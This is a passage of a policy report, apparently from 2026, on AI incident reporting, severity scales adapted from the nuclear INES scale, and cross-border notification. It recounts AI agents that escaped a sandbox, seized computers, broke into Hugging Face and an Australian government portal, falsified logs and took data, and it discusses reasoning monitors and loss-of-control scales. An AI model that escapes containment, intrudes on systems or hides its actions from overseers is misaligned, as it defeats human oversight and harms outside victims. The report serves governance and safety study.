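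A reasonable compromise would bar the authority from using a prompt, complete near-miss report as evidence for a penalty, while allowing the underlying facts to be used if obtained another way. The report would lose this protection if the company hid something, ignored the danger afterwards, or harmed an outsider. Under this rule, OpenAI could have reported its observations in May at little legal risk, and California could still have sued over the July attack with evidence it obtained by subpoena. Anyone whose systems an agent had entered would be told directly, regardless of what the authority kept confidential.

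Under this arrangement, outsiders could not tell whether the authority acts on near-miss reports. The nuclear industry's confidential exchanges have the same problem. Publishing yearly counts and the investigator's findings on the worst cases would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Checking the repair and passing on the lesson

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three break-ins. This is the best evidence from 2026 for sharing lessons. If other developers had received a notice about OpenAI's agents in late May, Anthropic might have started looking two months sooner.

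Six large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have had a voluntary agreement since March 2025 to share safety information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member firms. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI shared its observations from May under the agreement, but Anthropic searched its records only after the public announcement.

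Somebody also has to confirm that the repair works. Under the federal guidelines, developers should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. An outside inspector could check this with fairly little effort by rerunning the test and trying the same escape route. Ortega would go further and let the government require all relevant developers, not just the one that had the incident, to make the change.

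### Objections and replies

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that would have to report, thinks near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. It argues that broad mandates make important signals harder to spot, and that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a legal duty. The first concern is serious. If AI produced 300 near misses for each of the ten main cases known from 2026, an authority would receive 3,000 reports, about 18 times as many as the NRC received from nuclear operators in 2024. But that ratio comes from hospitals and includes every kind of slip, whereas the draft threshold covers only escapes and attempted intrusions, with failed minor attempts reported only as counts. CSET also found that voluntary channels in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. The forum's stronger argument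 is that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, so an authority should hire people to read near-miss reports before it asks for them.

A wider reporting duty could also make the developers that search most thoroughly appear the most dangerous. Publishing near misses as a rate would help. Anthropic's first search, for example, found about one break-in per 47,000 test runs. If one developer finds 40 near misses in a million runs and another finds five in 50,000, the first has eight times as many but a lower rate, at 4 per 100,000 runs against 10. *Deviant Machines* (2026) similarly calls for a count of contained cases as well as failures, which would show how often safeguards work. But a company could easily distort its rate by choosing to search runs that are unlikely to contain near misses. The law would need to set a minimum for what developers monitor, and perhaps let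 the investigator choose a sample of runs to search.

Hackers might also steal reports that describe unrepaired flaws. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents that reached Hugging Face had exploited a previously unknown flaw. Security researchers already deal with such flaws by telling the software's owner first and publishing after the repair. Incident reports could follow the same order. The notice would record that agents had escaped through a software service, and a restricted annex would hold the method until the flaw is repaired. This works less well for biology, where no repair makes a dangerous method safe to publish, so those annexes might have to stay closed permanently.

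The hardest objection to answer is that nobody may know whose agent caused an incident. For agents that run on a developer's own servers, the law could require the company to keep searchable logs and check them when a victim asks. That might have saved Hugging Face several days. But *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points to models that anyone can download and run. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. The original developer would have no logs of such an attack, and whoever launched it would be unlikely to report it. An authority would have to rely on victims and members of the public, which is why CSET recommends a reporting channel for them alongside the mandatory one. Their reports could reveal that a worm was spreading, but often not who had released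 it.

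## Whether AI incidents can be rated on a scale like the nuclear one

A California official told the state Assembly that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His answer covered only whether the attack had to be reported, so the public still did not know how bad it was. The companies' own grades didn't help much, since nobody can compare OpenAI's "warning shot" with Anthropic's colours from green to red. A shared severity rating would let people compare events across companies and countries and give the public some idea of how worried to be. It could also cover events that no law requires anyone to report.

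The IAEA warns against judging companies by the INES ratings of their events, and the same warning applies to AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that incident reports can increase because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them or because the press is paying more attention. A developer with four Level 2 events in a year may be careless, or it may run four times as many agents as its rivals.

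### The scales that already exist

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorts AI events into five tiers. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define them roughly as follows:

- A hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses belong here.
- A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.
- An incident leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.
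- A serious incident leads to death or to serious harm of one of those kinds. For infrastructure, the disruption must also be irreversible.
- A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

The OECD's definition of an "incident" requires actual harm, so an agent that leaves its sandbox and does no damage has created only a hazard. The tiers form separate scales for potential and actual harm, and the OECD does not say how their levels compare. It does not say, for example, whether a failure that nearly killed a thousand people, which is a serious hazard, ranks above a small financial loss, which is an incident. INES deals with this by putting both kinds of event on one scale, where a failure of safeguards alone can be rated as high as Level 3. Perset and Aranda also leave each country to decide what counts as serious, so two governments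 could put the same event in different tiers.

The OECD has built the tiers into a standard reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible questions to 29, of which seven are compulsory. Severity is compulsory, but the number of deaths and the size of any losses are optional, so a reader may get the tier without the facts that support it. People can select more than one tier, so the Hugging Face attack could be recorded as both an incident and a serious hazard, which is arguably the most accurate description.

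The OECD also runs a monitor that labels events from news reports. Its entry on the attack, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward. It labels the attack an "AI incident", the lowest tier for actual harm, because the breach damaged property and the organisation's assets. An AI system wrote that reasoning, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

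The most detailed thresholds come from MIT FutureTech, a research group that asked experts to forecast AI harms. Its scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown here:

| Level | Physical harm | Property damage | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
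| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

The steps are much wider than the tenfold steps of INES, so an accident that kills 100 people gets the same level as one that kills 900,000. The property column also has a gap, since damage of $50 billion fits neither Level 4 nor Level 5.

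Other scales have narrower purposes. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) presents one for networks such as telecommunications and energy. CSET's earlier scale appears in the AI Incident Database. Three more deal with loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs, while *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI evaluator Apollo Research, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) grade possible events.

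| Scale | Levels | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Nene | Low, moderate, high, critical | The extent of the disruption, from brief slowdowns to nationwide outages |
| AI Incident Database (CSET) | Negligible, minor, moderate, severe, critical | Harm that occurred or nearly occurred |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Up to 5 | How widespread and consistent the behaviour is, whether it involves concealment or harm, and whether controls still work |
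| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | Three degrees | How many people an event affects and how badly, and how hard it is to stop |
| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | Class 0, 1 or 2 | Whether the event justifies no real restrictions on critical infrastructure, some restrictions or a widespread emergency shutdown |

These scales would give very different pictures of the Hugging Face attack. On the MIT scale it would probably be minor, the second-lowest level. It would be Class 0 in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, because nobody had a reason to restrict critical infrastructure. But it might reach Level 4 out of 5 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, which lists strategic concealment and measurable harm among the signs of that level. The agents falsified some of their activity logs and took private data. (That scale is mainly about systems in public use, so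 a test may not fit it.)

The scales reasonably differ because one measures damage, another measures the response an event deserves, and another measures how much control has been lost. None of the AI scales appears to score damage and failed safeguards separately and then take the higher score, as INES does.

### Which parts of INES carry over

Harm is the hardest part of INES to copy. INES assessors can measure caesium and iodine in the same unit, but no conversion factor turns a stolen medical record or a false police tip into dollars or injuries. Some harms are also difficult to observe. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones, which have no material effect, and notes that data on tangible harms is more consistent and easier to analyse.

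The MIT scale sets separate thresholds for each kind of harm, so it does not have to convert one kind into another. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which describes an earlier use of such a scale, does not claim that a level means the same thing in every category. But MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. That instruction makes sense only if the levels are roughly equivalent, in which case one death counts about as much as $50 million of property damage. Governments make similar trade-offs when they decide how much to spend on road safety, so this one may be acceptable, but whoever runs the scale would have to defend it.

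An alternative is to rate each kind of harm separately. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses MIT data that covers ten kinds of harm, each split into direct, indirect and inferred, so every incident has 30 ratings. It treats the ratings as a ranking, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Separate ratings are more defensible than a single number but much less useful to someone who wants to know how worried to be. A new scale doesn't have to be perfectly consistent, though. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* suggests that some events at INES Level 3 belong at Level 2, even though nuclear assessors have a physical unit to work with.

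The INES criterion for barriers carries over to AI better. A reactor has physical layers that keep radioactive material in, while an AI developer has sandboxes, network restrictions and limits on what each account can do. An assessor with good logs can establish whether an agent got past one of these without having to put a value on the resulting harm. INES also uses the barrier criterion for damage that stays inside a facility. The closest AI equivalent is the agents' takeover of a research cluster at OpenAI, which would have been serious even if they had never reached Hugging Face.

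The defence-in-depth criterion carries over in part. An assessor can count how many of a developer's safeguards were working, but will find it harder to estimate how often they will be challenged. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on power cuts and pump failures, while developers have little comparable data on how often agents try to break out. That frequency also changes from model to model, and even during training. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and probe network settings became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack.

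Unlike a broken pump, an AI agent can also look for a second fault to exploit. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents combined several unknown flaws to get out. An AI scale should therefore probably begin by counting failed safeguards and add expected frequencies once there is enough data.

### Rating the Hugging Face attack

The scheme below is a hypothetical illustration, which no authority uses. It gives an event three scores:

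- $H$, for harm to outsiders, runs from 0 to 7. Damage below $10,000 scores 1. Damage of $10,000 to $1 million, or a breach of up to 1,000 people's identifiable data, scores 2. Larger losses and deaths score higher.
- $C$, for loss of control, runs from 0 to 5. A system that reaches something off limits scores 1. One that takes over computers scores 2 if the owners regain control within days, and 3 if the computers run an essential service such as a hospital. A system that nobody can stop scores 5.
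- $S$ is the number of safeguards that failed or were missing.

The final level $L$ is the highest of the three, with a cap $k$ on how far failed safeguards alone can raise it:

$$L = \max\bigl(H,\ C,\ \min(S, k)\bigr)$$

INES effectively sets $k$ at 3. Setting it at 0 would mean ignoring safeguards altogether.

Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data and had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. If that cost between $10,000 and $1 million, which is plausible but not certain, the harm score $H$ is 2. The agents also took control of computers at both companies, but the owners got control back and no essential service was involved, so $C$ is also 2.

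The safeguards are harder to count. The sandbox failure clearly counts, and so does the OpenAI staff's inadequate response to the warnings in late May. OpenAI was also not running its monitor of the agents' written reasoning, and it had left out the protections that surround its public products. OpenAI thinks the monitor would have caught the agents in time, and it found in later tests that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

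An assessor might still decide not to count safeguards that the company had deliberately left off for a test. The final level depends on that decision and on the cap:

| Safeguards counted as failed or missing | Safeguards ignored ($k = 0$) | Capped at 3, as in INES | Capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two: sandbox and staff response | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Three: also the reasoning monitor | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
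| Four: also the product protections | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

The same facts can therefore produce any rating from Level 2 to Level 4. Level 3 seems best. A safety system that staff have switched off protects a reactor no better than a broken one, and a developer shouldn't get a lower rating because it removed its safeguards on purpose. The higher cap, Level 4, is too high because INES classes events as accidents from that level up, and a limited theft of data should not be classed as one.

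The safeguards score would also have helped earlier. When OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in late May, there was no known harm. A scale based only on harm would have rated that event 0, whereas this one rates it at least Level 1 because the sandbox had failed.

The scheme would not help much with a recruitment system that discriminates against women, because such a system has no sandbox to escape and may be working as its owner intended. A scale for agents that get past their limits is probably more realistic to build than one for every harm AI can cause.

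### Objections

#### Early ratings may be wrong

On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. Four days later, the OECD's monitor attributed the breach to the "malfunction or misuse" of an AI system, leaving open which of the two it was, the most important question about the cause. On the hypothetical scale, the attack might have been rated a provisional Level 2 in July and Level 3 after OpenAI's full account in late August. The public could easily have taken the higher rating to mean that the attack had become worse, as many people probably did when Japan raised Fukushima's rating.

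The best reply is to publish a range at first, such as "Level 2 to 4", and explain every change, which would solve most of the problem. Using software to rate events quickly would not solve most of it. Mylius had a language model rate reports from the AI Incident Database, and his spot checks suggested that its ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of incidents. On a five-level scale, two points can separate a minor event from a severe one, so users should treat individual ratings with care. The project has since grown to cover about 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?*

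#### Developers would be rating themselves

Anthropic's first account of its own incidents was milder than its second, so a rating based on the first would probably have been too low. The AI Office or New York's new office could assign the ratings instead, as national officials do for INES, and could also publish its reasoning.

But an official can only rate an incident on the available evidence. The outside investigators at OpenAI had no remit to assess its safeguards, and the Hugging Face rating varied between Levels 2 and 4 depending on those safeguards. Until investigators have a legal right to evidence about safeguards, an official rating would still depend largely on the developer's own account.

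#### Many small harms can add up

Thousands of small frauds with faked voices could do more damage than one break-in, even if each fraud is rated 1. Perset and Aranda allow a series of small incidents to count as one serious incident, but they do not say how many it takes.

Abraham and colleagues offer a better answer, which is to rate the type of harm as well as the individual event. They borrow from the way health agencies track epidemics and place each type of harm in one of six phases:

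1. nobody has recorded a case;
2. cases are rare;
3. cases are growing faster than use of the technology, without effective controls;
4. cases are common and controls have made little difference;
5. cases are common, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe;
6. cases are rare because controls work.

A type of harm can move back to an earlier phase if the controls stop working. Abraham and colleagues tried the method on self-driving cars and on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). For cars, they could divide the number of incidents by the miles driven, because California collects both. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the stars that programmers gave eight projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars are a weak substitute because one star could represent a curious student or a criminal gang. Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models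 could not determine the phase reliably and that experts had to make the final decision.

Adding a yearly phase rating to the ratings of single events would address the objection if there is good data on use. For frontier agents, getting that data would require developers to disclose how many agents they run and for how long.

#### INES does not rate deliberate misuse

INES excludes malicious acts, but an AI scale could hardly do the same. Hugging Face at first assumed that an attacker was using either a hosted model or a freely available one. If such a scale had excluded attacks, officials would have had to wait for OpenAI's announcement before they could rate the event.

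An AI incident scale could rate harm and loss of control the same way whether or not they were intended, and record intent separately. The OECD's reporting form already has a field for how the AI system contributed, with intentional misuse among the options. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that China's cybersecurity standards body also includes attacks. It lists cyberattacks among ten categories of incident, and ranks severity partly by how important the affected service and data are and how serious the business losses are.

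The authority could hold back the safeguards score until after the repair, to avoid pointing attackers to a company with failed safeguards. This is good enough for most attacks, but governments would probably keep some of the worst ones secret, which would make comparisons between countries less reliable.

#### Nobody can recall a copied model

If thieves copy a model's weights, they can make more copies at almost no cost, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Radioactive contamination can also last for decades, but the material decays and does not multiply. An assessor can estimate how much radioactive material escaped, but the harm from a stolen model depends on what people later do with it.

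*The Loss of Control Playbook* suggests a partial answer, because it grades events by how hard they are to stop as well as by severity. An AI incident scale could likewise give any irreversible theft of model weights a high score for difficulty of control, even before the thieves have used the model.

That rule doesn't work for models no better than the ones anyone can download. Developers publish some capable models on purpose, and nobody can recall those either. Ortega leaves such models outside his reporting proposal. The extra danger from a theft is roughly the difference between the stolen model and the best free one, but no one can measure that difference well, and it shrinks as free models improve. INES has no precedent for a rating that should fall over time even though the facts of the incident stay the same. An authority could publish the control score and leave the harm score blank,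 but then the public would have no estimate of the harm from what might be the most serious kind of incident.

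## Notifying other countries

When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, no treaty required the US government to notify the Australian government of the accident. The Australian government heard from OpenAI only about a month after the company discovered the breach. The Early Notification Convention would have required the US to notify Australia of a reactor accident that threatened to spread dangerous radioactive material there.

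An AI version of the nuclear notification convention would have to settle what triggers a notice, which state sends it and to whom, what it contains, how soon it is due, which contact points states use, and whether military systems are covered. The nuclear rules on contact points would carry over almost unchanged, but the rules on what triggers a notice and which state sends it would need rewriting.

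### What would trigger a notice

The nuclear duty to notify applies to listed types of facilities when there is a risk to safety across a border. The list has a fairly good AI equivalent. A treaty could cover models above a training compute threshold, as California and EU laws already do, though the parties would have to agree on the threshold.

The border condition works much less well for AI. Most reactor faults release nothing that could reach another country, so nuclear notices are rare. An AI agent that gets onto the open internet can reach a server on another continent within a second, so almost any escape "may" cross a border. Governments would need another way to identify the few events worth an urgent call.

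Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight tests for this purpose. An assessor takes them in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If not, the assessor discards it.
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. Did the model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights get out, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
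4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats the whole cluster as one incident.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that will affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

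There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

The third test draws on the World Health Organization's rules, under which a government must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* gives two reasons for not waiting for proof of harm: there is little time to intervene, and no single party can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer may notice that someone has copied its weights but not see what the thieves do with them.

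None of the tests depends on whether anyone intended the harm. Gomez and colleagues left intent out because investigators can rarely establish it early, and because the health rules apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. A government could therefore send a warning before it knew whether an AI agent had escaped or somebody had hijacked it.

#### Ten incidents and their results

Gomez and colleagues tried the tests on ten incidents, then varied the facts to see what would change the outcome.

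| Incident | Result | Deciding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | 3 |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | 4 and 5 |
| Researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for agents, in under three minutes | Alert | 8 |
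| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | 4 and 5 |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Not stated |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard | 1 |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | 2 |
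| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | 1 |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-written news | Escalate | 4, 6 and 7 |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 4, 6 and 7 |

Two of the five escalations look doubtful. According to Gomez and colleagues, treating the Grok images and the ChatGPT users as clusters pushed both cases over the severity threshold, but neither reached Level 4 in any single category under the scale's own descriptions. On a strict reading, both should probably have been alerts. Gomez and colleagues blame the scale, which has no good category for distress or loss of dignity. That seems fair, but a government that would rather not notify anyone could apply the scale just as strictly.

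The coding agent is the only loss-of-control case in the sample, but it did not trigger immediate escalation under the third test. This is probably because nobody had identified the operator or the model, so it was impossible to show that a developer had lost control.

The third test might trigger too many notices if governments applied it to the incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face attack would clearly warrant escalation, but so might the German wiki and perhaps all of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI. A foreign ministry that received 80 urgent calls about one company would soon stop treating them as urgent. A treaty could reserve urgent notices for agents that are still at large or have entered systems abroad, and let governments send the rest as routine alerts.

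Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might reach different results. They want governments and companies to try the tests in joint exercises. They also found that the tests suit sudden events better than continuous harms. The effect of chatbots on users' mental health, for example, has no clear beginning and crosses borders all the time, so it would trigger either a permanent alarm or none. For such harms they propose agreeing on a normal rate and notifying others when the rate rises abnormally. Nobody has agreed on those rates yet, and developers hold most of the data needed to set them.

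### Who tells whom, and how soon

#### The notifying state

The nuclear convention makes the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility responsible for notifying other countries. For a power station, that is almost always one state. But suppose an American company's model runs in a Norwegian data centre, a Brazilian customer gives it a task, and the model breaks into a Japanese hospital's computers. The United States, Norway and Brazil could each claim that one of the others should notify Japan.

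The best-placed country to warn the others is probably the one that can order the company running the model to hand over its logs, because it can get the facts fastest. That would be the United States in both the example and the Medicare case. This rule does not work for a model that people download and run themselves, so the first country to detect the incident would have to warn the others.

#### The recipients

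Under the nuclear convention, countries send warnings to the IAEA and to states that may be physically affected. An AI treaty would need a longer list of recipients because a flaw in a model, unlike damage to a reactor, exists in every copy, and a flaw in a sandbox exists wherever another company uses the same software. Countries whose systems an agent has entered need a full notice, while others need a short alert listing what to check.

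AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA to pass on the messages. The network of national AI safety institutes that governments launched in 2024 is one candidate, but China was not among its founding members.

#### The contents

Most of the nuclear notice has a plausible AI counterpart:

| What a nuclear notice gives | What an AI notice could give |
|---|---|
| The facility and the nature of the accident | The model, who was running it and what task it had |
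| The assumed or established cause | The same, including whether anybody instructed the agent to do it |
| What escaped, and how much | Which data, credentials or weights got out |
| Wind and water conditions | The network addresses the agent uses and the flaw it exploits |
| Radiation measurements | Logs from the affected computers |
| Protective measures | Addresses to block, passwords to reset and software to update |
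| How the release will probably behave | Whether the agent is still running |

The first notice of an AI incident should leave out the method of attack, because a government with its own hackers could use a software flaw that has not been repaired. Wind forecasts shared after a nuclear accident do not carry this risk, since no one can use them as a weapon.

Export controls could also hinder notification. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list, partly to stop AI from escaping control. If a detailed incident notice counted as an export of technology, officials might need a licence to send it. A treaty could exempt emergency notices from export controls.

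#### The deadline

The nuclear convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. The World Health Organization's rules give a government 24 hours to give notice once it has assessed an outbreak as reportable. That limit would be a sensible maximum for AI as well.

Notifying other countries within 24 hours may still be too slow if the government first has to wait for the company's report. From January, New York will give developers up to 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. If the federal government learned of the incident at the end of that period and took another 24 hours to notify a foreign government, the warning would arrive after four days. OpenAI's agents were on Hugging Face's servers for only about three days. Developers should therefore warn victims directly, in any country, while the channel between governments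 serves mainly to warn everyone else and prevent misunderstandings.

#### Contact points

Contact points are the easiest part of the nuclear model to copy. Each government would name an office that can be reached at any hour, which would cost little and reveal no secrets. With such an office, Australia would not have had to rely on an email to a public inbox.

A government that receives a warning also has to pass it to the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Moscow, but the warning never reached Russia's radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A notice about an escaped AI agent would have to reach the people defending computer networks, and probably military commanders too.

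### Military systems

The nuclear convention covers military reactors but not weapons. An AI treaty could hardly make the same division, because armed forces can use the same models as everyone else. If the treaty exempted every model an army uses, a government could exempt a frontier model by buying access to it. Exempting particular military uses would be safer. The EU AI Act does roughly this by excluding systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

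The second of the eight tests has a similar weakness. Gomez and colleagues defer to existing exclusions and propose none of their own, so they discarded the Israeli targeting case without assessing how much harm it did. Under a treaty with that rule, each government could reduce its duty to notify by widening its own military exclusion.

States sometimes agree to warn each other about military accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a nuclear war. They did not trust each other, but both wanted to avoid an unintended war. An AI treaty could include a similarly narrow promise to notify a country when a military AI agent accidentally gets into its systems, and leave notice of other military incidents voluntary.

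### The channel between the United States and China

The closest thing to an AI notification treaty is a channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up in September 2026. Earlier talks focused on misuse. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations at the Beijing summit in May were planning a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

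On 20 September, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that the two officials had discussed issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted.

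The agreement followed President Xi's state visit to Washington. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both the next day. The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI). This difference is probably unimportant. The lack of detail is a more serious problem. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would send.

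On 28 September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Yet on 3 October *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Bessent may have given the interview before the announcement, or the governments may have agreed to have a channel without agreeing how to use it. He said the talks had covered uncontrolled agents, as well as non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological threats.

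He said in a speech on 10 November that either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. The two countries also expected to compare how they review advanced models before release. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

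Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but does not make clear what these are. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle concerns military decisions and does not require either country to report an accident.

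As of early December, neither government appears to have published a definition of a reportable incident, a deadline or a form for notices. It is also unclear whether the round of the dialogue planned for November took place.

#### Two gaps in the plan

As Bessent describes it, each government is responsible for "its models". This works for a model that an American company runs on its own servers. But many of the best Chinese models are free to download, and Bessent complained that people can import them anywhere without guardrails. If somebody in Texas ran a Chinese model that attacked a hospital, the US government would almost certainly know before the Chinese government did.

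Bessent also mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Anthropic may have been better placed to notice this than anyone in China. A duty to report any incident you detect, whoever made the model, would cover both examples.

The other gap is that no general US law requires an AI company to report an incident to the federal government, and California doesn't have to pass on the reports it receives. The United States could therefore promise in good faith to warn China of an incident and be unable to do so because the company had not reported it. The Chinese government may hear of incidents sooner, because since November 2025 it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

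The channel also does not help third countries. A telephone line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia learn more about its Medicare portal. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the arrangement sets a precedent other countries may follow. If they follow it with bilateral agreements, ten countries would need 45 to cover every pair. A single treaty would be simpler, but Trump's position in Shenzhen makes one unlikely for now.

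### Proposals for a wider system

An OpenAI policy paper proposes that countries adopt common severity levels and reporting thresholds. This would make it easier for governments to notify each other of a "serious incident", which is difficult when they define the term differently. It would also suit OpenAI, which would rather deal with one threshold than with several. But common levels do not determine which governments must notify which others, and countries could agree on a threshold as high as California's and then have almost nothing to report.

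Scientists from China and Western countries made a broader proposal in Venice in 2024, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called for agreements committing national AI safety authorities to incident reporting, model registration and contingency plans. A notification treaty depends on national reporting, which these authorities would provide, much as nuclear regulators do.

Gomez and colleagues cite the Early Notification Convention alongside the rules for health, finance and cybersecurity. They found that most of these fields treat cross-border spread as a separate reason to escalate, and that health, nuclear safety and cybersecurity all require some events to be reported unconditionally. The Future Society, an AI governance organisation where their collaborator Caio Machado works, distinguished incidents from emergencies and crises in a 2025 explainer and argued that governments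 should prepare for crises before they happen. Such preparation matters for notification because a government can make little use of a notice if it has no plan for responding.

The EU already has a legal basis for sharing some of what it learns. Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, the Commission and member states may, where necessary, exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have confidentiality arrangements that give adequate protection. The AI Office could use this to tell Australia or Canada about a report from OpenAI. But the article doesn't require sharing or set a deadline. The confidentiality arrangement could also take months to negotiate, so the article is better suited to exchanging full incident reports than to sending an emergency warning.

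### Whether governments would report

A treaty is worth little if governments keep quiet when it matters. Their choice depends roughly on four things. Let $R$ be the cost of reporting, including lost secrets and blame, and $B$ the benefit of reporting promptly, such as getting help or avoiding retaliation. Let $q$ be the probability that others would otherwise discover the incident and trace it, and $D$ the damage to a government caught hiding it. A government that weighs only its own interests reports if:

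$$B + qD > R$$

Suppose reporting an incident harms a government by 10 units, being caught hiding it harms the government by 50, and reporting has no other benefit. The government then reports only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. If a prompt warning is itself worth 8 units to the government, the threshold falls to 4 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that even a small chance of exposure can be enough when a warning has some value of its own.

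#### The cost of reporting

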